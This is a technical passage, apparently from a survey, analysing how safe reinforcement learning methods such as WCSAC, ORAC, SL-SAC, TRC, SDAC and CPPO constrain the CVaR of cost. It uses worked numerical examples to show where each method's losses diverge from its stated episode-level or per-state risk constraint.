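The compounding makes nested CVaR very large in long episodes. Suppose an episode has ten independent steps, each with a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, and let α = 0.1. As in the two-step example, the worst tenth of each step's outcomes consists entirely of 10s, so each backup adds 10 and the nested CVaR is 100. The episode's total cost is 100 only if all ten steps incur the cost, which has probability 10⁻¹⁰.

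The episode CVaR is much lower, at about 28.5, compared with a mean of 10 over all episodes. About 7% of all episodes have three or more costly steps, and the rest of the worst tenth have exactly two. With 1,000 such steps, nested CVaR is 10,000, the highest cost possible, while episode CVaR is only about 1,170 and the mean is 1,000. Good luck in some steps tends to offset bad luck in others, and the nested recursion does not account for this.

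Costs in safe reinforcement learning are often rarer than this. Suppose a robot runs for 1,000 steps, and each step independently costs 1 with probability 0.01. The mean episode cost is 10 and the episode CVaR is about 16, well within a budget of 25. The CVaR of a single step is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, so the nested CVaR is 100, ten times the mean. Whenever costs are independent and each step's probability of a cost is below α, nested CVaR is the mean divided by α. A nested budget of 25 is then equivalent to an average-cost budget of 2.5 and does not constrain the tail separately.

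### Equal distributions with unequal values

Most critics of nested CVaR object that its value is hard to interpret. Unlike episode CVaR, nested CVaR is not *law-invariant*, so its value can change even if the distribution of the total cost stays the same. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that giving up law invariance makes dynamic programming over the original states possible again.

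*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two policies that differ only in their last action and have the same distribution of total reward. At α = 0.2, the paper reports a static CVaR of 0.41 for both policies but nested CVaRs of 0.33 and 0.36. The rewards printed with the example assign two values to one state and do not reproduce these figures, so the example is weak evidence on its own.

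Nested CVaR can differ between two routes that have the same distribution of episode costs. Suppose one route has a 1% chance of a collision that costs 10, all in a single step. Another route has a 10% chance of leading the robot close to a hazard, where it has a 10% chance of the same collision. On both routes, 1% of episodes cost 10 and the rest cost nothing, so the episode CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. The nested CVaR is 1 on the first route and 10 on the second, so a limit of 5 on the nested CVaR would rule out the second route but allow the first.

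Zhao and colleagues study agents that learn from comparisons between pairs of complete episodes. This matters a great deal there, because people who judge only the totals would have no preference between the two policies. They also find that a nested objective can be harder to learn. Their bound on the algorithm's losses during learning worsens as the rarest reachable state becomes less likely, and they show that this is unavoidable for some problems. Their bound for the static objective does not depend on that probability.

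Defenders can answer that the two routes are different. On the second, one robot in ten reaches a place where it has a 10% chance of colliding, and an operator watching might well want it to stop. Coache and Jaimungal (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, make the general point that a measure of the total alone ignores how that total builds up over time. This is a good reply if someone will reassess the robot during the episode, or if its risk at each moment matters in itself. It is less convincing if the budget applies to the completed episode, as it usually does in safe reinforcement learning.

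Majumdar and Pavone concede that a compounded measure is harder to interpret than a measure of the total, and they leave open whether the conflict is avoidable. Their requirements for a sensible risk measure include law invariance, because two tasks with the same distribution of costs should require the same deposit. The compounded measure they recommend is law-invariant at each step but not for the episode's total.

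### Methods that nest

A learning algorithm can compute nested CVaR only if it can estimate a tail inside each backup. An ordinary transition from a replay buffer contains just one next state, and the CVaR of a single number is that number. A critic trained on such targets with the usual squared error learns their average, so the risk aversion disappears. Tamar and colleagues avoid this in their 2015 paper by assuming that the algorithm can draw several independent next states for any state and action. That is easy in a simulator that can return to a chosen state, but a physical robot can rarely repeat a moment exactly. The paper's actor-critic method approximates the nested value function, uses it to estimate the policy gradient, and searches for a locally optimal policy. It works for any coherent risk measure that meets some technical conditions.

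Coache and Jaimungal extend the approach to *convex* risk measures, a broader class in which doubling every cost need not double the risk. Their actor-critic uses neural networks to handle continuous states and actions, and its policies may change with the time step. They test it on trading, hedging financial options and steering a robot around obstacles. Rigter describes another deep method of this kind, which learns a model of the environment from a fixed dataset. It applies a risk-sensitive Bellman equation inside the model, so the policy avoids actions whose outcomes the data leave uncertain.

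All three methods optimise a risk measure without a separate limit on cost. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) applies nested coherent risk to constraints as well as to the objective. It handles the constraints with Lagrange multipliers and solves the resulting Bellman equation by optimisation. However, this is a planning method that works from given transition probabilities, not a deep learning algorithm.

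Constraints also weaken one of the main attractions of nesting. Ruszczyński's result shows that minimising a single nested value requires no memory. But safe reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward under a limit on cost, and memory can help there even if the limit is nested. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and then always reaches the same junction, where a shortcut earns one unit of reward but always incurs a cost of 10. Let the nested budget be 10 and α = 0.1. A robot that takes the shortcut only when it has incurred no cost always finishes with a total cost of exactly 10, so it stays within budget and earns the reward in 90% of episodes. A memoryless policy cannot take the shortcut without exceeding the budget, because any chance of taking it adds to the 10 that the first step already contributes to the nested value.

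Most deep safe-RL critics that use CVaR are not nested. In one of the methods that Tetteh and Fleming test, the cost critic predicts 32 quantiles of the discounted future cost, and the policy's penalty averages the highest of them. Like WCSAC's critic, it estimates the CVaR of the remaining cost, so it is not nested.

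## The case for bounding the CVaR of remaining cost at every state

Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) bases its safety rule on Γ(s,a), the CVaR of the cost still to come from a given state and action. It extends soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, so that it keeps exploring. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, call a policy safe if

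Γ(sₜ,aₜ) ≤ d for all t

along the trajectories that the policy produces. The rule covers every state the agent reaches and every action it may take there, and d is the same at the last step as at the first.

They motivate the rule with a two-step problem. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, for neither. The cost limit is 1.95. A method that limits average cost settles on moving about 90% of the time. An agent that moves at the first step then has an expected total cost of 1.9, which is within the limit, but 81% of all episodes cost 2. Under the CVaR rule with α = 0.1, an agent that moves at the first step may move again with probability at most 9.5%, since Γ then reaches the limit, 1 + 0.095/0.1 = 1.95. The rule never binds at the second step, because at most one unit of cost is still to come.

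### From the definition to the losses

The 2021 version of WCSAC has a critic that predicts the mean Q and the variance V of the discounted remaining cost, and it treats the distribution as normal. The CVaR then has a simple formula:

Γ(s,a) = Q(s,a) + k · √V(s,a), with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function, and k is about 0.8 at α = 0.5 and about 1.75 at α = 0.1. The critic learns V by backup, as it learns Q. The variance at one step is γ² times the sum of the average variance remaining after the next step and the variance of the next step's mean.

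A normal curve fits rare costs poorly. In the earlier example with two independent steps, the second step costs 10 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3. The formula gives a Γ of about 6.3 at α = 0.1, but the true value is 10. With a limit of 8, the algorithm would wrongly treat this step as safe. In the journal version, Yang and colleagues warn about such underestimates and add a second critic, an implicit quantile network. It takes a fraction between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the cost at that quantile. To estimate Γ, the algorithm draws several fractions at random from the top α and averages the outputs.

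Γ then enters two losses. The policy minimises

E[ β log π(a|s) − Qʳ(s,a) + λ Γ(s,a) ]

where Qʳ is the reward critic's prediction and β sets how much the algorithm values randomness. The Lagrange multiplier λ minimises

E[ λ (d − Γ(s,a)) ]

so λ falls while the average Γ is below d and rises while it is above. In both losses the states come from the replay buffer and the actions come from the current policy. The pseudocode of the 2021 paper draws a batch from the buffer at each gradient step and uses it to update the critics, the policy and λ. The definition of safety covers every t, but the only thing that λ responds to is an average over stored states.

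### Every state, the start state or the average stored state

The journal version, published online in 2022 and in print in 2023, keeps the every-step definition, but the optimisation problem that follows it has the constraint CVaR(C) ≤ d, in which t does not appear. The meaning of C is somewhat unclear. Yang and colleagues first define the cost return as the undiscounted total over an episode, then use C as shorthand for the discounted cost from a given state and action. They later remark that the constraint seems to apply to the distribution of initial states, which suggests that they meant the cost from the start of the episode.

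The multiplier loss did not change to match. It still averages d − Γ over states from the replay buffer, and the journal version's description of its algorithm has batches from the buffer updating all the parameters. There are therefore three constraints in this work:

- at every state: Γ(sₜ,aₜ) ≤ d for all t
- at the start: CVaR(C) ≤ d
- on average over stored states: E[Γ(s,a)] ≤ d

A small example shows how the start, every-state and average constraints differ. A robot starts at A, where it incurs no cost. It then moves to B with probability p, where it incurs a cost of 100, and otherwise to a harmless state. Let d = 25 and α = 0.1, with no discounting. If p = 0.02, Γ at A is 0.02 × 100/0.1 = 20, so the start constraint holds, but the every-state constraint fails because Γ at B is 100. If p = 0.04, Γ at A is 40, so the start constraint fails too. Half of the stored states are visits to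 A, and the other half, which are visits to B or the harmless state, have an average Γ of 0.04 × 100 = 4. The overall average is therefore 22, so the average constraint holds and λ falls.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint is defined on initial states, while they sample states from the replay buffer. They argue that this is valid if discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because each visited state can then count as an initial state. They add that the mismatch between old data and the current policy shrinks during training, and that sampling from the buffer works well in practice even when these conditions don't hold.

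There is a better argument for the average when α = 1, where Γ is simply the mean. It depends on how WCSAC converts the budget. Because the critic discounts, the algorithm replaces d with

d (1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ) T)

where T is the maximum episode length. For d = 25, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, this gives 2.5. Now consider one unit of cost at step 500. It adds 1 to the remaining cost at that step, 0.99 at the step before, 0.98 at the step before that and so on, which comes to about 100 in total. Averaged over 1,000 steps, it contributes about 0.1, which is the same factor that turned 25 into 2.5. The average over stored states therefore meets the converted limit at roughly the point where the mean episode cost meets d. Costs in the first hundred steps or so count for less, because few states come before them. The argument breaks down for α below 1, because the CVaRs at separate states do not add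 up to the CVaR of the episode.

The conversion assumes equal cost at every step, which Yang and colleagues say is not strictly correct. It also makes the every-state constraint a limit on roughly the next hundred steps. A robot about to incur five units of cost in quick succession breaks the limit of 2.5, even if it incurs no other cost in the episode.

### An acceptable tail from wherever the agent stands

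A bound on episode CVaR can permit very dangerous behaviour in situations that are rare enough. Suppose the robot at B could avoid the cost of 100 by stopping and giving up some reward. With p = 0.02, the start constraint would let it carry on because so few episodes reach B, but that rarity does not protect a person standing at B. A bound at every state would make the robot stop. It would also protect an owner who later began episodes at B, where a policy that met only the start constraint could incur the full cost every time.

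Some tasks have no natural beginning. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) train a controller to keep indoor temperatures comfortable through occasional power cuts in CityLearn, a simulator of energy use in buildings. An episode lasts 720 steps, or one month, and the limit on cost is 720. Tenants have no reason to care when the month began, so a limit on future discomfort, applied at every hour, may suit them better than a monthly budget.

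Γ also takes little computation. Yang and colleagues note that estimating CVaR directly from samples takes too much computation over long horizons. WCSAC's critic can learn from every stored transition, including those from older policies, whereas Tamar, Glassner and Mannor's gradient learns only from the highest-cost episodes. The policy also gets a risk estimate for each action without waiting for the episode to end, and the networks need no extra input to track the cost so far.

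Because Γ depends on the action, the penalty also applies to the choice that creates the risk. McCarthy and colleagues illustrate this with GuardedMaze, a gridworld with two routes to a goal. The short route passes through a block where a guard is present in 15% of episodes, but the agent cannot see whether the guard is there. Passing through costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it. The long route earns less reward and always costs 4. With a limit of 5, a constraint on average cost allows the short route because its mean cost is 4.7. At α = 0.05 the short route has a Γ of 20, so the agent receives a large penalty as soon as it turns towards that route. Episode CVaR would also favour the long route, because the agent incurs no cost before choosing.

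### The cost already incurred

Γ leaves out past cost, and WCSAC compares Γ with the same d throughout the episode. An agent that has already incurred a cost of d may therefore incur it again. Suppose d = 25 and α = 0.1, and an accident at the first step costs 25 in 5% of episodes. After the accident, the agent takes a route that is certain to cost another 25. Γ is 25 on that route, so the bound allows it, and the episode ends with a total cost of 50.

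The bound at the start does not prevent this. If all the other episodes cost nothing, the worst tenth average 0.05 × 50/0.1 = 25, so Γ is within the limit at the start as well. Episode CVaR is also 25, so a limit on it would allow the same policy. But a bound at every state does not hold the robot to what is left of its budget, as an owner might expect it to.

Ignoring past cost matters more when it affects the agent's choices. In the earlier junction example, the shortcut has a Γ of 20 both for a robot that arrives with a cost of 20 and for one that arrives with none. That is within the budget of 25, yet always taking the shortcut gives an episode CVaR of 30. Γ exceeds the budget only at the start, where the robot has no choice to make. If half of the stored states are starts and half are junctions, their average Γ equals the budget, so λ does not change. Even if λ rose, it would penalise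 the shortcut equally for both robots, whereas the best policy restricts only the one that has already incurred a cost.

Defenders of the per-state bound can argue that past cost should not affect how much risk is acceptable now. If each unit of cost is a collision with a different person, a robot's clean record does not protect the next person in its way. It then looks hard to justify the best policy under episode CVaR, which lets a robot with a clean record take the shortcut every time. This is a good argument for limiting future cost, but a weaker one for the papers' actual constraints, because the papers present d as a limit on the cost of an episode.

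One possible fix is to require the cost so far plus Γ(s,a) to stay within d. The agent would then have to track its cost so far, as in Bäuerle and Ott's construction, which would make the method more complicated. The rule would also be stricter than a bound on episode CVaR, and sometimes impossible to meet. For example, a robot with a budget of 25 could not satisfy it after an accident with a cost of 26, whatever it did next.

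### What ORAC kept and changed

For their method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), McCarthy and colleagues state the constraint as a limit on the CVaR of the discounted sum of costs under the policy. In the training objective, they replace this CVaR with the output of a critic that depends on the current state and action, which they describe as an approximation of the CVaR of the whole sum. Partway through an episode, however, the critic estimates the CVaR of only the remaining discounted cost. The pseudocode updates the networks and λ by the standard WCSAC approach, so the losses still don't match the stated constraint.

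ORAC changes how the agent explores. In GuardedMaze with a 15% chance of a guard, WCSAC found the long route in only six of ten training runs. McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimated the route's cost and so explored it too little. ORAC trains several cost critics and, for each quantile, takes their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Averaging the highest of these quantiles gives an optimistic estimate of Γ, which is lower where the critics disagree. ORAC also makes an optimistic estimate of reward. It then shifts the agent's action in the direction that raises estimated reward minus weighted risk, and limits how far the exploring policy can move from the learned one. ORAC found the long route in all ten runs.

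The weight on risk during exploration is

max( 0, λ − (d − Γ̂(s,a)) )

where Γ̂ is the optimistic estimate. With λ = 3 and a limit of 5, the weight is 2 if Γ̂ is 4 and 5 if Γ̂ is 7. The penalty therefore responds to whether this particular state and action exceed the limit, which is closer to the every-state definition than WCSAC's single λ. But it affects only the data that the agent collects. The policy that McCarthy and colleagues evaluate still learns from losses averaged over the replay buffer.

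In the larger environments, they replace the risk estimate itself, because the quantile version of WCSAC failed to meet its CVaR limits there. The replacement, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a threshold ν that is not recomputed for each state:

ν + E[(Z(s,a) − ν)⁺] / α

where Z(s,a) is the discounted remaining cost. An outer loop searches for a good ν. The true Γ is the minimum of this expression over ν, so a shared threshold can overstate the risk at a state but cannot understate it if the critic is accurate. The formula resembles the one behind Bäuerle and Ott's method, but they reduce the threshold as costs arrive. In the version that McCarthy and colleagues describe, ν stays the same however much the agent has already incurred.

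### Realised episode costs in the multiplier

A critic that underestimates the tail can mislead both the policy and λ. Yang and colleagues saw this with the normal approximation in two of their navigation tasks, where λ settled at a small value although the trained policies were still over budget. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (SL-SAC) changes the multiplier for this reason. It keeps the total costs of recent episodes in a sliding window W and applies the update

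λ ← max( 0, λ + η (CVaR(W) − d) )

where η is the step size. Suppose the window holds 20 episodes, of which 18 cost 10 and two cost 100, and d = 25. The mean is 19, so a multiplier based on average cost would fall. At α = 0.5, the value in SL-SAC's main experiments, the worst ten episodes average 28 and λ rises.

The window holds undiscounted totals, so SL-SAC can compare them with the budget without converting it. SL-SAC also measures the tail over complete episodes, as a bound on episode CVaR requires, although the policy changes while the window fills.

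The policy loss still contains λ times the critic's estimate of Γ(s,a), so the critic determines which actions look risky. As in WCSAC, the critic's estimate does not depend on past cost. In the junction example, λ would now rise when the measured episode CVaR exceeded 25, but the penalty on the shortcut would still be the same for both robots.

SL-SAC also has a theoretical bound on the error in its critic's CVaR. If δ is the root mean square error of the predicted quantiles at some state and action, the CVaR error there is at most δ/√α. That is about 1.4δ at α = 0.5 but 10δ at α = 0.01, so guaranteeing the same CVaR accuracy for a small tail requires a much more accurate critic. Another theorem assumes a particular family of tail shapes and bounds the probability that the cost exceeds the limit. For exponential tails, the bound is α/e, or about 18% at α = 0.5. The theorem treats the risk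 level as a confidence level, while elsewhere in the paper the same symbol means the tail mass, but the two readings agree at 0.5. Both results concern the discounted cost from a single state and action, whereas the multiplier uses the undiscounted cost of the episode.

### A tail over time steps

"Per-stage" risk can also mean something quite different from Γ. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply CVaR to the reward or cost of individual time steps. They work with rewards. In terms of costs, their constraint is

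CVaR( c(s,a) ) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

where the pair (s,a) comes from a randomly chosen step of a randomly chosen episode, and discounting makes early steps more likely. This distribution of states and actions is the policy's *occupancy measure*. The tail consists of the worst fraction α of time steps, pooled across all episodes.

Pooling the steps removes the information about which costs occurred in the same episode. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes and none in the rest, while another incurs a cost of 10 in every episode. Each episode has 1,000 steps, each violation costs 1, and violations are equally likely at every step. Under both policies, 1% of steps have a cost of 1, so at α = 0.1 the worst tenth of steps has an average cost of 0.1, or 100 over 1,000 equally weighted steps. Lee and colleagues' measure is therefore the same for both policies, although the first has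 an episode CVaR of 100 and the second 10.

In return, the problem becomes much easier to solve. Optimized certainty equivalents are a class of risk measures that, like CVaR, turn into an ordinary expectation once a threshold is fixed. With CVaR and a fixed threshold ν, each step has the adjusted cost

ν + (c − ν)⁺ / α

and the constraint limits the expected discounted sum of these adjusted costs. Standard algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation can then train the policy, while an outer procedure adjusts ν. Lee and colleagues prove that replacing the constraint with a Lagrangian penalty does not change the best achievable value, provided that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare for every threshold in a region around the best one. They note that earlier work on the CVaR of the whole return, including that of Chow and colleagues, has no comparable result.

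The measure is most useful when steps can differ greatly in severity, for example when the cost is the force of a robot's contact with a person. It adds little when every violation has a cost of one unit and violations occur in less than a fraction α of steps, because the constraint is then only a tighter limit on average cost, as with the nested CVaR of rare, independent costs.

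## The case for estimating the episode's CVaR from its start

A method can estimate the tail of the whole episode without giving the policy a memory. The policy still sees only the current state, but the constraint applies once, to the total cost from the start of the episode. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, maximise expected reward subject to

CVaR(C_γ) ≤ d_γ

where C_γ is the discounted cost of an episode that begins in a randomly drawn start state, and d_γ is the budget in discounted units. They allow 0.025 units of cost per step, which is 25 over 1,000 steps, and divide this by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, d_γ is 2.5.

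### Averaging first, then taking the tail

TRC (trust region conditional value at risk) uses two averages over start states:

m = E[V(s₀)] and q = E[S(s₀)]

V(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s, and S(s) is the expected square of that cost. The variance of C_γ is then q − m², and the normal-curve formula familiar from WCSAC turns it into a CVaR:

CVaR(C_γ) ≈ m + k · √(q − m²)

The multiplier k is the same as before, about 1.75 at α = 0.1. But WCSAC applies the formula at each state and then averages the results, while TRC averages first and applies the formula once.

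A critic can learn S much as it learns V. If this step costs c and the rest of the episode costs C′, the square of the total is (c + γC′)² = c² + 2γcC′ + γ²C′². The target for S(s) is therefore c² + 2γcV(s′) + γ²S(s′).

Averaging the CVaRs of separate starts can underestimate the episode CVaR when some starts are more dangerous than others. In Safety Gym, the robot simulator that Kim and Oh use, the goal task places eight hazards at random in each episode. Suppose half of the layouts are easy, with a mean episode cost of 8, and half are hard, with a mean of 24. Costs are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 4. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is about 15 for an easy layout and 31 for a hard one, so the average is 23, which is within a budget of 25. But nearly all of the worst tenth of episodes come from hard layouts, so the true episode CVaR is 29.6, which exceeds the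 budget.

TRC's formula includes the difference between the two kinds of layout in its variance. The expected squares for the two kinds are 80 and 592, so q is 336, m is 16 and the variance is 336 − 16² = 80. Variation within each kind contributes 16 of this, and the difference between the kinds contributes 64. The formula gives a CVaR of 31.7, which is slightly too high because the combined distribution has two peaks, but it correctly shows that the policy is over budget.

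The average of per-start CVaRs never exceeds the episode CVaR, whatever the cost distribution. This is because, in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the average uses the best threshold ν for each start state, while the episode CVaR uses one threshold for all of them.

Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, report that WCSAC's average costs on four Safety Gym tasks hardly changed between α = 0.25 and α = 1, although α = 0.25 should make it much more cautious. They attribute this to WCSAC's constraint, which is an expectation of risk measures and not a risk measure of the total cost. That can be only part of the explanation, because an average of per-state CVaRs is still higher than an average of means unless the costs that follow any given state vary little. The experiment also compared complete algorithms, which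 differ in more than their constraints.

The second moment also depends on whether costs fall in the same episodes. A policy that costs 100 in 10% of episodes and nothing in the rest has the same mean as one that costs 10 in every episode, but their second moments are 1,000 and 100. Lee and colleagues' measure over time steps could not distinguish the two policies. At α = 0.1, TRC's formula gives a CVaR of about 63 for the first policy and 10 for the second. The true values are 100 and 10, so the formula ranks the policies correctly but badly underestimates the first one's CVaR.

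### Predicting the next policy's tail

To update the policy safely, TRC has to predict the CVaR of a policy that it has not yet run. It borrows its approach from Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017 for limits on average cost. Each update may change the policy only a little, and the set of permitted changes is called the trust region. Within it, data from the current policy π can predict how a new policy π′ would do:

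m̂(π′) = m + E[ w · A_V(s,a) ] / (1 − γ)

q̂(π′) = q + E[ w · A_S(s,a) ] / (1 − γ²)

The weight w = π′(a|s)/π(a|s) is how many times as likely the new policy is as the current one to take action a in state s. The advantage A_V is the extra cost of the action over the current policy's average in that state, and A_S is the same comparison for the squared cost. The first expectation weights a state at step t by γᵗ, and the second by γ²ᵗ.

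Kim and Oh then prove an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR:

CVaR(C_γ under π′) ≤ m̂ + k · √(q̂ − m̂²) + B · D

D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The coefficient B combines the possible prediction errors and grows quickly as γ approaches 1. The proof starts by replacing the left-hand side with the formula for a normal distribution, so the theorem bounds that formula's value, not the CVaR of a non-normal distribution.

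The last term would make learning very slow. Suppose the new policy moves 1% of its probability in some state to an action that costs one unit more. With γ = 0.99, one part of B · D then adds about 2 to the constrained value, whose limit is 2.5. Kim and Oh drop the term, as earlier trust-region methods do, and instead limit the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, another measure of how far they differ. They solve the remaining problem using linear approximations of the reward and the CVaR. If no policy change within the divergence limit meets the CVaR limit, the update ignores reward and only reduces the estimated CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming accurately describe such methods as forming surrogates for the CVaR of trajectory cost, because without the dropped term the theorem no longer guarantees that the next policy stays within the CVaR limit.

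The omission does little harm for average cost when steps are small, because the resulting error shrinks with the square of the policy change. For the second moment, the part of the error involving the interaction between past and future cost shrinks only in proportion to the policy change, so it can alter the direction of the update no matter how small the step is.

Suppose the first step of an episode always costs 10. At the second step, the policy chooses an action that costs another 10 with probability p, and a free action otherwise. The costly action raises the total from 10 to 20 and its square from 100 to 400, an increase of 300. But A_S at the second step uses only the squares of the remaining cost, 0 and 100, so q̂ includes an increase of only 100. The predicted mean m̂ doesn't have this error. If p rises from 0.10 to 0.11, with α = 0.1 and no discounting, TRC's formula applied to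 the true moments rises from 16.3 to 16.6, but its prediction for the new policy falls to 16.0.

An update based on this prediction would make the costly action more likely in an attempt to reduce the tail. TRC re-estimates m and q every round, so its new estimates would show that the policy had got worse. But its next correction could be in the wrong direction again, because the update partly leaves out the cost already incurred, which the constraint includes.

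How often this happens on real tasks is unclear, and TRC did well in Kim and Oh's tests. With α = 0.125 and a limit of 0.025 per step, they report CVaRs of 0.016 to 0.019 for TRC on three simulated robots, compared with 0.041 to 0.058 for CPO. They calculated these values from the mean and variance of hazard entries, using the CVaR formula for a normal distribution, not by averaging the worst episodes. They also ran the policies on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot. TRC hit no obstacles in ten episodes, while CPO hit an obstacle in four of its ten, but a sample of ten should include only about one episode from the worst 12.5%.

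### Reusing old data

TRC discards its data after every update. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) introduces OffTRC, a successor that adds a replay buffer. OffTRC still estimates m and q from new steps taken by the current policy, but it estimates the corrections for π′ from the buffer, reweighting each action by how likely the older policy was to take it. The trust region shrinks as the current policy moves away from the policies that filled the buffer, and when they are far apart, the algorithm can hardly change the policy.

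OffTRC has its own upper bound, with an error term that depends on the product of two distances, one from the buffer's policy to the new policy and the other from the current policy to the new policy. Kim and Oh again drop this term. Their proof also uses the same expected future cost for the old and new policies, which leaves out the interaction in the two-step example. If the buffer holds only the current policy's data, the stated bound on the error in q̂ fails in that example for small enough changes in p.

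The estimates of m and q can depend on very few start states. In the main experiments the agent collects 1,000 new steps before each update, and a Safety Gym episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, so a batch usually has only one start state. Such a batch gives no direct information about how starts differ, and those differences were the reason for averaging the second moment. When Kim and Oh raised the number of new steps per update from 500 to 2,000 on one task, hazard entries fell from 0.0016 to 0.0006 per step and reward fell from 15.3 to 13.9. They explain that m and q become less accurate with less new data.

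### A full distribution reduced to two moments

Kim, Lee and Oh's safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC) can handle several kinds of cost at once, such as poor balance and mistimed footsteps in a walking robot, with a separate limit for each. Every constraint has the same form as TRC's, m + k · √(q − m²), and averages V and S over start states. Kim and colleagues call it a mean-std constraint, not a CVaR constraint.

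SDAC's main novelty in estimation is the critic's training target. A one-step target relies heavily on the critic's prediction at the next state, so errors can persist. An n-step target adds up n observed costs before using a prediction, which reduces that bias but makes the target noisier. SDAC's TD(λ) target mixes the distributions from targets of all lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step, and corrects for the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data. (This λ is not the Lagrange multiplier.) In a two-state toy problem, the average distance between the predicted and true distributions after 25 rounds was 2.8 with λ = 0, 0.9 with λ = 0.9 and 1.1 with λ = 1.

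At each state and action, this target estimates the distribution of the remaining discounted cost under the current policy. Kim and colleagues prove that repeated backups converge to that distribution. The critic therefore learns the same kind of distribution as WCSAC's critic. Its estimate covers the whole episode only when the algorithm evaluates it at start states.

The policy update then uses only the mean and mean square of the predicted quantiles. Pooling the quantiles from many start states would give an estimate of the episode's CVaR without a normal approximation, but the trust-region predictions exist only for the two moments. SDAC also uses TRC's prediction of q. Kim and colleagues state that the surrogates have the same gradients as the constraints they replace, but the two-step example shows that this is false for the second moment.

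Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the mean-std measure is not coherent, because it can fall when costs rise. Suppose a policy costs 10 in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Its mean is 9 and its standard deviation is 3, so at α = 0.1 it scores 14.3. If the other 10% also cost 10, the standard deviation drops to zero and the score falls to 10, although no episode has improved. Kim and colleagues suggest using CVaR itself with an auxiliary threshold, as Chow and colleagues did, but warn that the threshold can destabilise training.

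### CPPO line by line

CVaR proximal policy optimisation (CPPO) needs no assumption about shape. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, estimate the tail from complete trajectories. However, they constrain the tail of reward, not cost. Their rule is that the lowest-earning fraction α of episodes must have an average return of at least β. Writing R for the discounted reward of a whole trajectory, the constraint is

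max over η of { η − E[(η − R)⁺] / α } ≥ β

This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turned upside down, with η as the threshold. Each round of the algorithm goes as follows.

First, the current policy generates N trajectories. The algorithm records the return R of each one and uses a value network to estimate the advantage of each action.

It then raises the threshold η when fewer than a fraction α of the trajectories have returns of η or less, and lowers it when more than that do, so η settles at the α-quantile of the returns.

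The policy update has two parts. The first is ordinary proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes better-than-expected actions more likely but clips the objective so that one update gains nothing from moving the policy very far. The second makes the actions in bad trajectories less likely, by subtracting

(λ/α) · (η − R)⁺ · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

averaged over the N trajectories. If α = 0.1, η = 50 and a trajectory earns 30, every action in it gets a weight of 200λ, whether or not it contributed to the poor result. PPO's clipping does not cover this part. The detailed pseudocode gives both parts the same sign, which would push reward down, but the derivation in the main text gives them opposite signs, so this looks like a misprint.

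Next, the multiplier λ rises while the estimated tail return is below β and falls while it is above β. The algorithm fits the value network to the observed rewards as usual, and finally resets β.

Because of that last step, CPPO doesn't enforce a fixed bound. Ying and colleagues argue that a constant β makes no sense while the policy is improving, so they set it to the average return of the worst K of the N trajectories in the previous round, with K/N larger than α. If α is 0.1 and K/N is 0.2, the worst tenth of trajectories must average at least as high a return as the worst fifth did in the previous round. Within one batch, the worst tenth can never average more than the worst fifth, so a policy that stops improving will generally miss the bound, and λ will keep rising and put more weight on bad episodes.

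This suits the paper's goal of robustness to disturbances rather than compliance with a safety budget. Its five simulated locomotion tasks have no separate cost signal. Across these tasks, with ten training runs each, CPPO earned the highest average reward, for example 182.5 against 122.0 for PPO on Swimmer. It was also more robust on some tasks when Ying and colleagues changed the robot's mass or added noise to its observations.

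CPPO can bound episode cost if −C replaces the return R and β is held fixed at −d. The tail term uses episode totals instead of a critic's predictions, so C can be undiscounted. The term also avoids the gap in TRC's update, because an action late in a high-cost episode gets a weight based on the whole episode's cost. However, the term is noisy because only the worst few trajectories contribute to it. When Kim and Oh ran CPPO as a baseline with TRC's cost limit of 0.025, it ended with a reported CVaR of 0.124 on one task and 0.052 on another. They attribute this to the variance of the sampled CVaR and the instability of the multiplier.

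### One constraint and standard tools

The best argument for these methods is that they target the quantity a safety limit usually describes. A dangerous state counts in proportion to how often episodes reach it, and a cost counts equally wherever in the episode it occurs, apart from discounting. Each kind of cost has one constraint, instead of one for every state, so a designer can say what the limit means without referring to the replay buffer.

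Methods that estimate the episode's CVaR from its start also add little to existing algorithms. The policy network takes no extra input, and TRC adds one critic, for the squared cost, to an existing method. Trust-region methods have no Lagrange multiplier that can overshoot. Kim and Oh found that many early violations could drive WCSAC's multiplier so high that the policy became far too cautious, and in the OffTRC experiments, robots trained with WCSAC stopped moving on two tasks. SDAC extends the trust-region approach to policies that break several limits at once by looking for a single update that reduces all the violated costs.

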